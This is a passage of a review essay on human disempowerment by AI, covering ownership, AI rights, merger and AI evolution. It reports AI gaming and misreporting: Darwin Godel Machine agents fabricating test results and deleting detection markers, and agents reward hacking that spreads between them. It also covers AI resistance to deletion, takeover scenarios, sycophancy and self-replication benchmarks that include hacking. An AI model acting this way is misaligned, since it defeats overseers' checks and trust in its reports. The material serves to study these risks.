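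There is also some evidence about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs or value judgements, or lead someone to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more frequent, though perhaps only because different people were sending feedback. Users also rated such conversations above average, which fits Kulveit's claim that people can give up influence willingly. Developers who train on users' approval may therefore encourage people to do so. But the study mostly measured the potential for harm, and relying on a chatbot for personal matters does not prevent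 someone from voting.

### Would human owners stay in charge?

Davidson argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income will go to owners, who are human. The owners wouldn't need to understand the new economy, because AI could invest for them. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* added that shareholders today have little idea what their companies do and still receive the profits.

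Beren Millidge disputed this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Europe's landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, yet within two centuries they were minor players. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to newcomers. Millidge expects AIs to be the newcomers in the next round of growth. If the original owners kept 99 per cent of their share in each round, they would have about half of it left after 69 rounds, but if they kept only half each time, they would have less than 1 per cent after seven.

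The arithmetic is right, but the industrialists could legally own what they earned. An AI that can't own anything can't save, so the leaks go to other people. Davidson sees no reason competition would push humans to let AIs own capital, since someone who wants to get rich can have an AI run the business and keep the proceeds themselves. Millidge's argument about control is better. Shareholders already struggle to supervise managers, and would struggle far more with AI managers that were faster and cleverer than they were. They might still collect dividends from companies they no longer directed.

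Even if ownership protects owners, most people own little. *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, partly because they could hire better managers. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a permanent ruling caste with less reason to care about everyone else. Davidson accepts this danger and thinks power concentrated among a few people is far more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. The two outcomes may differ little for people who own no shares.

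Property also depends on courts and police, so owners would rely heavily on the state. One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that someone who loses their savings today can still work, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Without wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

### Loyal advisers

Davidson doubts that presidents and chief executives would lose power, mainly because truthful AI advisers could warn people before it was too late. These leaders are few in number, they would see the danger coming, and AI could help them reach agreements. He also thinks that handing decisions to AI that really served human interests could greatly improve on human government.

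Kulveit asks whom such an AI would serve. If a government's AIs are loyal to the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the AIs propose. If they are loyal to the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship. Davidson replied that officials could notice the first problem and change the AIs' goals, and that an AI loyal to the state should pursue its official aims, such as protecting the population. That works if the aims are clear and somebody still has the authority to change them.

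In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Kulveit argues that giving every citizen a loyal AI would not be enough, because companies and governments could afford better ones. A citizen who sues a large company today faces a better legal team, but its lawyers are human and a clever opponent can outwit them. A cheap AI might have no such chance against an expensive one. A company's AIs could also share information and pursue one aim, while millions of personal AIs would be serving people who disagree. Kulveit still thinks personal AIs would help, but believes people would also need a state committed to keeping citizens powerful. One reader proposed that the state do this through a public system in which every citizen's AI is equally capable and the AIs debate as a vast parliament.

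People don't always act on good advice, as decades of warnings about climate change show. Another co-author suggested that some leaders might knowingly let their AIs take over after a century in exchange for wealth and power until then. Rivals would then feel pressure to do the same.

### Votes and resistance

Voters could tax AI firms and share out the money, much as Moravec proposed. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes concrete discussions of the idea among federal lawmakers, state governments and industry leaders in the United States. Davidson suggests using the tax to give everyone a stake in the market and letting them spend only the returns, so that their incomes wouldn't depend on a new act of generosity each year. *Position* urges governments to pass AI taxes early, while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens.

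People may also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out society's resistance to catastrophe. He expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives. Torres likewise thinks that people who plan a willing handover to AI haven't considered how the public would react. There are early signs of politics responding before the damage occurs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, argues that the conflict over AI and work may extend well beyond compensating people who have already lost out.

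Kulveit answers that formal power can outlive real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much they collect or how the money is spent. A reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. The history supports the reader's account of how kings lost power, but it also supports Kulveit's point that the crown and its ceremonies can survive the loss.

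Much therefore depends on timing, because a general strike is a serious threat only while most production needs workers. Davidson would leave most of the problem until it appears, because a gradual change gives people time to understand it. But people could lose the means of resisting during that time, so it would be safer to settle voting rights, taxes and public ownership while workers can still strike effectively.

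### From subordination to displacement

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. If humanity's share fell to 1 per cent of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, people would have ten times as much as before. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need to live.

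*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes disempowerment as permanent when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, even if they remain numerous and prosperous.

Displacement would also require machines to compete with people for land, energy or water, and nobody with power to be both willing and able to reserve enough for human use. Keeping everyone alive might cost a tiny part of a vast economy, especially if families stayed small. In the discussion of Davidson's notes, a defender of the paper agreed that a few very rich owners could easily afford it, but doubted that they would always choose to. They might prefer to upload everyone to save money, or to spend the resources on digital minds they considered better than humans. Successionism could therefore be fatal to people protected only by their rulers' goodwill.

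## The view that humans and machines can live side by side or merge

Several writers have looked for something more dependable than goodwill to keep humans safe from machines. Others expect the problem to disappear because humans will merge with them.

### Living off the uploads

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines that the first machines to take over most human jobs will be uploads, which he calls ems, short for emulations. An em would remember the life of the person whose brain was scanned to make it, and could be as eager, tired or ashamed as anyone else. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) explains that cheap copying would soon produce trillions of ems, mostly copies of fewer than a thousand clever and hard-working people. This many workers would push wages down almost to the cost of keeping an em running. A typical em would think a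 thousand times faster than a human, and the economy would double every month or faster.

Ems would live in a few dense cities, packed with hot computer hardware and probably unfit for humans. Humans would keep most of the rest of the Earth and live comfortably on their investments in the em economy. If those investments doubled every month, $1,000 would grow to about $4 million in a year. But Hanson accepts that people without assets, insurance or charity could starve in a robot economy. Moravec's retirement plan would tax the robot firms to support such people. Hanson puts more trust in saving, and he argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings now, with secure property rights later, could keep many descendants alive.

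The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), thought biological humans would have a great life in Hanson's world. He said robots would dominate us no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. But shareholders can count on courts and police to protect them from their workers, and in Hanson's world ems would do most of the work of the courts and police too.

### Why machines might respect old property

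Hanson argues that machines would need contracts and property for their own dealings. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he proposes that older generations pay younger ones, under contract, to support them and preserve old loyalties. Later generations would hesitate to break those contracts, because doing so could unravel the contract law their own society depended on. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire to. A sensible retiree would worry more about whether the inhabitants robbed people than about their values. This protection works only if machines settle disputes with humans under the same law they use among themselves.

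*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains how such a law could survive without any kindness. It treats law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed. A machine that wanted to rob humans would have to recruit a majority in secret, and everyone it approached would have a reason to report it. Even if the plot succeeded, the plotters would have shown that a majority can get away with robbing a minority, and some of them might be robbed next. Guive Assadi defends a similar view in AXRP's *48* (2026), a podcast episode about giving AIs property rights. AIs should especially fear being next, since newer models keep making older ones obsolete.

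The argument fails if one machine is more powerful than all the others combined, because that machine needs no allies. It also fails if there is an obvious line between those the law protects and those it doesn't. American settlers took land from Native Americans and broke treaties with them, but kept enforcing contracts among themselves. Machines could likewise rob humans without expecting to rob one another.

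Robbery can also continue after it has begun to damage trade. Around 1600, the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. According to a history quoted in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese because they couldn't recover loans from a merchant in prison. Hanson was right that such seizures spread distrust, but the king and the nobles could do little to stop them.

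Machines might be able to harm humans without breaking the law. A reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that high inflation could wipe out old savings. The reader also imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal, and asked on what grounds 10 billion humans could object.

Hanson thinks the main danger is war or revolution among the ems. If the law collapsed, humans couldn't defend their wealth. Retired ems, who would run more slowly, would face the same danger and might help humans keep the peace. But the peace would have to last through a human retirement of 40 years. In that time a typical em would experience 40,000 years, and no human legal system has lasted a tenth as long.

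In 2016, Hanson expected brain emulations ("ems") within about a century, and thought ordinary AI would need two to four centuries to do almost all jobs. That order now looks wrong, since AI already does a great deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. Humans may therefore have to entrust their savings to machines much less like them than ems would be.

### Rights in exchange for peace

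The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want humans to give AIs a stake in the law on purpose. They are concerned with AIs that can carry out long plans and whose goals conflict with ours. Under current law, a company may delete or retrain such an AI whenever it likes. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, which gives humans a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the situation with these payoffs:

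| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gains more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. A peace treaty wouldn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce the treaty.

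Courts can enforce small bargains, however. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already do. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time, then make another deal. In their model, each deal gives both sides 3 units, so after 1,667 deals each side has earned more than the 5,000 units it could have gained from a surprise attack.

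The model ignores any preference for getting things sooner. Salib and Goldstein say that including one would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But if the preference is strong enough, no number of deals will do. If each side values the next deal at a fraction *d* of the present one, an endless series of deals is worth

3 / (1 − *d*)

This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. An AI that discounted each successive deal by 0.1 per cent would value all future trade at 3,000, so it would do better to attack. The condition is easy to meet if the two sides make a deal every minute, but much harder if they make one a year.

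Trade also doesn't remove the danger of a war that neither side wants. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still the best response. Peace requires less trust when trade is worth more. If future trade is worth 10,000 to each side, an AI should choose peace unless it thinks the chance of a human attack is above five in six. If trade is worth only 5,001, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to make attacking the better choice. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would signal that humans mean to cooperate.

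The rights could also make punishment effective, because an AI with savings can be fined, while one that expects to be deleted anyway has little to fear from the law. Assadi makes much the same point in *The case for AI property rights*, though he accepts that some AIs would have goals so vicious that they would rebel regardless.

Salib and Goldstein's plan depends on humans having something that AIs want. AIs could buy our land and minerals, but only once, so in the long run human labour has to stay valuable. That is possible even if AIs do every job better. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. She is still better off paying an accountant $300 to do it, because her half-hour is worth $500. In the same way, an AI that was short of computer chips might hire people to look after its servers so it could use all its chips for more valuable work.

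If the AI were short of energy instead, the same reasoning would count against keeping human workers, who need energy to stay alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". Trade would also fail to protect us from an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity with almost no losses of its own. Even when both sides gain from trade, human wages may be too low to live on.

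The plan could also speed up the gradual loss of power that Millidge described. Davidson saw no reason why competition would push people to let AIs own capital, but Salib and Goldstein would allow it deliberately. They would deny AIs any right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep secrets, which would slow the AIs' rise. Humans might still own a smaller share of the world every year, so the plan's best outcome is peace rather than continued human control.

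### A planet the machines need, or don't want

James Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia hypothesis that living things help to keep the planet fit for life, thought that machines would need the living Earth. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that AI would give rise to electronic beings that designed their own successors and thought 10,000 times faster than people. They would regard us much as we regard plants. But they would still need living things, which help to cool the Earth by drawing carbon dioxide out of the air, because the Sun is slowly growing hotter. Lovelock put the limit for both organic and electronic life on Earth at about 50°C. Electronics can stand more heat, but he thought that a hotter ocean planet would be too corrosive for them.

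His argument requires machines to stay on Earth and to have no better way of cooling it than its living things. If they learned to shade the planet with mirrors, or moved somewhere colder, they could do without those living things. Even if they did need them, they would have more reason to protect forests and plankton than people. Humans have been warming the planet, so a machine that valued a cool Earth might prefer fewer of us.

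In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that AI "abhors water", would prefer the vacuum of space and has no reason to fight us for a wet planet. He thinks the Earth appeals to AI mainly because we are here. People already work late into the night to build data centres, expand power supplies and mine rare minerals, and they need little upkeep. He asks why a superintelligence would get rid of such good servants.

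Stock's preference for space is doubtful on engineering grounds. Computers produce a lot of heat. On Earth, air and water can carry it away, but in a vacuum computers can lose it only by radiation.

Humans are useful to machines for now, but this is Butler's old argument about livestock, and it holds only until machines can do the work more cheaply themselves. Stock describes how the arrangement could end. An AI that had tired of us would wait a hundred years while people handed over their transport, commerce and factories to it and trained robots to do everything that humans do. Then it would switch itself off, and the world would go dark. Stock doesn't believe this would happen, but people might well automate all those things for their own convenience, and by then they would no longer be useful as servants. Their safety would depend on the AI being grateful, curious about its makers, or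 rich enough not to mind giving them a little energy.

### Kurzweil's merger

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that humans would be safer among many kinds of robots and human–robot mixtures, because a would-be robber would find it harder to tell who was an acceptable target. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the distinction between humans and machines to disappear. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that people will add computing power to their brains. He expects tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to connect its outer layer, the neocortex, to external computers during the 2030s. The biological part of the mind would stay much the same while the artificial part kept growing. He thinks people will have multiplied their intelligence about a millionfold by 2045. Nearly all of a person's thinking would then happen in machines,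 and uploading the rest would be a small further step.

Kurzweil takes the problem of personal identity seriously. If someone scanned your brain and built a copy while you slept, you wouldn't agree to die in the morning because the copy existed. Yet replacing your brain a few cells at a time could produce the same machine. He trusts the gradual method because the pattern that makes up the person continues throughout. This will probably not satisfy people who deny that a person can survive uploading, but gradual replacement at least avoids leaving a discarded original behind.

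Merger would protect humans only if brain interfaces arrived before independent AI left people far behind, and if most people could get them. If the interfaces came too late, unaltered humans would be in the same position as Hanson's retirees. Existing implants help some paralysed people move a cursor or turn attempted speech into text, but they are far from making anyone more intelligent. Even if the interfaces came in time, whoever ran the remote computers would control most of each user's mind.

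### A new evolutionary individual

Humans and machines might merge without implants. In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg published "Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?", an article in PNAS on whether humans and AI could come to evolve as a single unit. Bownds (2025) reproduces its opening under the same title. Rainey developed the idea further in 2026 in the French journal *Comptes Rendus*.

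In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) uses "evolutionary individual" to mean a whole on which natural selection can act. For a human and an AI to form one, Lewontin's three conditions (variation, heredity and differences in fitness) must hold for the combination, not just for one partner. A woman and her phone don't qualify, however much she relies on it, because her children don't reliably inherit the partnership. Even language, which children learn from the people around them, has changed human evolution without creating a new individual.

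AI comes from within the human lineage, whereas the complex cell formed from two separate microbes. Rainey calls a transition that arises within a lineage "autogenic". He warns that people could easily miss it because they would still think of AI as a tool. He also shows that something produced within a lineage can harm it. The facial tumours that spread among Tasmanian devils began as one animal's cells and now evolve as an independent lineage.

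Rainey describes three ways in which humans and AI could move towards forming such an individual:

- **AI that persists without reproducing.** The PNAS article imagines a system that spreads through the world's networks, advising people and learning from them. It would change which people did well. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) gives as early signs AI's influence on people's choice of partner, careers and access to education. But the combination would have no offspring, so this falls short of a new individual. It would come close if institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.
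- **AI that reproduces independently.** Such AIs would evolve by themselves and could then form partnerships with humans, as two microbes once did. The partners' interests might diverge, so each would need ways to punish or avoid a partner that cheated.
- **AI that children inherit.** Rainey had already proposed this in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, where children receive devices with algorithms copied from their parents' devices. Nobody would have to alter human genes, because a reliable rule of inheritance is enough. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

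Inherited AI fits the definition well, but selection on families would be extremely slow. Even with a 10 per cent advantage, a type of family that started as 1 per cent of the population would need about 1,250 years to become the majority, and the technology would have changed beyond recognition long before then. Heredity would also be weak if companies kept sending the same updates to every family's AI.

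Businesses could evolve much faster. They already vary and compete, but they don't normally have offspring that inherit their ways of working. Rainey suggests this could change if a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system. Someone could copy the system to a new site, where it would recruit staff and build a similar company. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that copied themselves most reliably. These would probably select, train and keep people who complied with the system. This would reverse Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dogs, because the AI-run companies would select people for docility, at least through hiring.

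### The servant organelle

In every known transition of this kind, the parts lost much of their independence. Rainey finds the complex cell especially instructive because its two founders ended up unequal. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. In a human–AI individual, the AI might take control and leave humans in a role like the mitochondrion's. Having invented AI would not protect us, because selection acting on the whole individual does not depend on where its parts came from.

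Hochberg is calmer about this. He told the Max Planck Institute that such a transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because past transitions had produced more complex and stable forms of life. That is true of the whole cell, but mitochondria lost their independence in the process, and people, unlike mitochondria, have wishes that such a loss could frustrate. Mitochondria are very successful by most biological measures, so a humanity that resembled them could be numerous and healthy yet completely subordinate.

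A human–AI individual might not have a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a combination could have some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to become a cognitive individual. The merger Rainey and Hochberg describe could therefore happen without giving anyone the enlarged mind that Kurzweil promises.

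### Would the whole discard its human part?

The human part of a merged mind might not survive even if it is useful, because a slow part can hold everything else back. Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, and a merged mind does 99 hours' worth of it a million times faster but leaves the rest to its biological brain. The job still takes about an hour. A purely artificial rival that did all of it at the higher speed would finish in about a third of a second. If speed decided who survived, selection would remove the human part, and merging would only have delayed the displacement of humans.

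Kurzweil can reply that people needn't keep their slower biological brains, since they can upload their minds. Uploads would then have to compete with AIs that never had human minds. Hanson thinks such AIs might eventually displace uploads, which he calls ems, though he considers this less certain than the displacement of humans because uploads have more ways to improve. Engineers could modify uploads gradually and could also build parts of their minds into other robots. But they would mainly keep the changes that made uploads more productive. After enough changes, an upload might be fast enough to survive but have very little in common with the person it came from.

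Another reply is that a whole can't discard a part it needs to reproduce, which is how nearly all complex cells have kept their mitochondria for more than a billion years. In Rainey and Hochberg's scenario, humans would likewise provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information. But a part is safe only while nothing else can do its job. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria completely after acquiring bacterial genes that took over their essential function. Robots that could build and power computers without human help would make humans replaceable in the same way.

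A law could also require human judgement in companies or governments run largely by AI, even though this would slow them down. Many countries similarly keep juries because they want ordinary citizens to have a say, although a judge alone would reach a verdict sooner. The law would have to bind every serious competitor, since any that escaped it could work thousands of times faster.

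## Whether AI systems already evolve

The arguments of Hendrycks, Müller's group and Rainey all depend on whether AI meets Lewontin's three conditions of variation, heredity and differential reproduction. Simple computer programs have met all three for more than thirty years. Today's AI systems are harder to judge because many meet only some of the conditions by themselves, and people supply the rest.

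### Tierra and Avida

Ray (1991) argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that selection by an experimenter could never be as creative as natural selection, so he gave the programs in Tierra no goal and let them compete for processor time and memory. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that after the parasites, hosts immune to them appeared, and then hyper-parasites that stole from other programs. When a parasite borrowed one hyper-parasite's copying code, the code overwrote the parasite's record of its own location and size, so the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite instead (Ray, 1995). Programs also became shorter. The smallest had 22 instructions, compared with the ancestor's 80, and reproduced almost six times as fast.

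Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, so Ray invented a machine language of only 32 instructions that could better survive mutation. He also ran Tierra on a simulated computer, and his creatures were only data outside it. He feared that if they had evolved in the code of real machines, they might have become viruses that kept changing and were hard to eradicate.

In Avida, a later system, programs also copy themselves and compete for processor time and space (*Monomer abundance distribution patterns as a universal biosignature*, 2011). In such systems, researchers can either breed programs using a scoring rule or let them evolve as an ecosystem with no set target (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, 2018).

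Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster so he could study another trait. Whenever a mutant appeared, the system measured its speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. He switched to random inputs, like those in the main population. The organisms then evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking speeds in the main population and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

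These programs were not aware of being tested, so selection can produce deceptive behaviour without any intelligence. This weakens Boudry and Friederich's claim that breeders can remove a trait they dislike. But Ofria's organisms copied themselves, and the faster ones benefited from any gap in his test. A commercial AI that deceives its testers is copied only if its developer then chooses to copy it.

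### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started an archive with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and the code that governs how the model uses its tools. In each round, an agent from the archive modified a copy of its own code. The new agent took a programming test and joined the archive if it could still edit code, which about half of the new agents could.

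An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + *n*) × 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5)))

where *α* is the share of test problems it solves and *n* is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves half the problems is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth of them, if neither has offspring. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, their chances are almost equal. The rule favours success but keeps less popular lines alive.

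After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped. A version that always modified its most recent working agent reached only 23 per cent on SWE-bench, and one that always chose the top scorer reached 39.7 per cent. Performance dropped twice in the best agent's line of descent. Its code also worked with a newer language model, scoring 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the original code.

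These agents vary, inherit their parents' code, and leave more offspring if they score well, so the system meets all of Lewontin's conditions. But the researchers wrote the rule for choosing parents, and the agents could not edit it. One SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, and the agents could not pay for another.

Some newer systems leave less to their designers. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, estimates how productive an agent's whole line of descendants will be (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Harris's model predicts that selection will favour something close to this productivity in the long run.

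Even with people in charge of selection, the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes produced agents with unwanted behavior. The language model tended to fabricate tool use, for example by writing that its code had passed tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this behavior through selection. Their software added special markers to the record whenever an agent used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had fabricated the tool use. One descendant scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications because it had deleted the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector relied on those markers, so it could no longer catch the model fabricating tool use.

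Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this sort of cheating was more common when the agents could see it. They noticed the cheating because they had a readable record of every change. Selecting on scores alone would have favored the cheating agent over the one that had made real progress.

AI systems can also use an evolutionary search without evolving themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its agents had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents reached it in about 88 hours and spent another 17 verifying it with the proof checker Lean. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* compares their search to evolution because they tried many approaches and built on the promising ones. The approaches, rather than the agents, varied and left descendants.

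### AI that copies itself

Feral evolution would require AIs that can reproduce without human help, and researchers have been measuring how close current systems are to doing so. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that agents had made working copies of themselves in 50 per cent of trials with one openly available model and 90 per cent with another. The agents already had access to the machine that would hold the copy.

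The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the RepliBench benchmark to measure the separate skills an AI system would need to copy itself in the outside world, such as obtaining computing power. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by Palisade Research in May 2026, went further by testing whether an agent could break into another computer and install a working model there.

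| Model running the agent | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |

The researchers also demonstrated a chain of three hops, in which each new copy broke into another machine and produced the next.

The highest score came from a model copying another model's weights. Claude and GPT installed Qwen, an open model, rather than themselves. They copied Qwen as a cell copies a virus, so any evolutionary benefit would have gone to Qwen's lineage. Among the models that copied themselves, the newer Qwen did better than one more than four times its size. Selection for copying might therefore favour small models over more capable ones, much as it favoured short programs in Tierra.

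These results show reproduction and very accurate heredity, but not variation, because an exact copy of a model's weights contains nothing new. If several different models were spreading, selection could favour the best copier among them, but it would then have no differences left to act on.

### Can a language model evolve?

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tried to add the missing variation with tiny language models that respond to the prompt "Let there be life!" by writing a program. Running the program trains a new model to write the same program, and any copying mistakes are mutations. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation in the others was fatal, so ordinary code was as brittle as Ray had said. Hintze then added lines that the computer ignores. One offspring had a harmless spelling mistake in one of these lines.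 All 20 of its own offspring inherited the mistake, as did all 20 offspring of one of those.

Selection worked too. Hintze gave each of 100 models the same amount of computing, and each used what was left after its own training to produce offspring. The ancestor was a deliberately poor copier, and only 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations the figure was 92 per cent, mostly because of two mutations that had spread through the whole population. In an earlier experiment that rewarded only speed, a mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 places for parents. The population died out in the next generation because those offspring couldn't copy themselves.

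The method takes a lot of computing time for a useful model. Hintze tried it on Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, by training an offspring on its parent's output. After about two days on a powerful rented chip, the offspring had only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on standard tests. Hintze estimated that 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one high-end consumer graphics card.

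Letting models copy their weights with small random changes takes much less computation, but when Hintze ran 400 populations this way, none got far with the simple task it was selected for. Many accumulated fatal errors and died out. In twelve populations, a mutation disabled the line of code that caused mutations. These perfect copiers took over because none of their offspring were defective, and their populations then stopped evolving.

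Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not on a path to Darwinian evolution at present. A model that copies its weights and then trains the copy further might be an exception, but Hintze did not test this. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improved a great deal by rewriting the code around the model, while the model's weights stayed fixed. A self-copying agent that carried such code and passed on its edits would have heritable variation with almost no extra compute. Nobody has yet reported an agent doing this outside an experiment, but self-copying and code rewriting each now work in the laboratory.

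### Selection by users and markets

Commercial models already vary, and they inherit a good deal from one another through shared weights, designs and training data. Some of this inheritance is hard to see. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a model passed on a trait through data that didn't mention it. In one, a model that had been told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The paper also cites evidence that hidden behaviours can survive later safety training, so developers can't always remove a trait they know about.

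Customers and developers then decide which models to keep. The best-known attempt by users to influence that decision concerned OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made the model flatter people excessively, and said it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback. That August it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who thought of the model as a friend or partner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and made GPT-5 warmer. Another campaign failed in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT and said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

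GPT-4o stayed in service for about six extra months because of how it made people feel, and its successor was given some of the same warmth. This is selection and inheritance in Hendrycks's broad sense, and it didn't require the model to want to survive. But OpenAI made every decision and eventually withdrew the model despite protests, so the episode is also a good example of what Boudry and Friederich call domestication.

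The evidence on whether competition rewards good behaviour is mixed. Users' approval helped produce the flattering update, but the flattery became so obvious that public ridicule helped get rid of it. That fits the simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues, where accuracy rose or fell depending on what the market charged for.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Bad habits can also pass between AIs already in use. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to cheat and to report a problem they couldn't solve. Cheating usually meant writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer the test expected.

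Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7 per cent of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence telling teams that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

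Rejecting cheats only partly discouraged other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if the system had not yet accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record left the earlier cheat unlabelled, compared with 82 per cent when it marked the cheat as accepted.

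Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds in networks without warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

This might be heredity or only imitation. Gong and colleagues warn that finding the same fault in several related systems doesn't prove that one passed it to another, since the fault may have a common cause. Every agent here faced the same faulty test, but Vaid's comparisons largely rule that out as the cause, because agents with the same test and model behaved very differently depending on what they saw. The agents copied the idea of cheating, though each wrote its own code.

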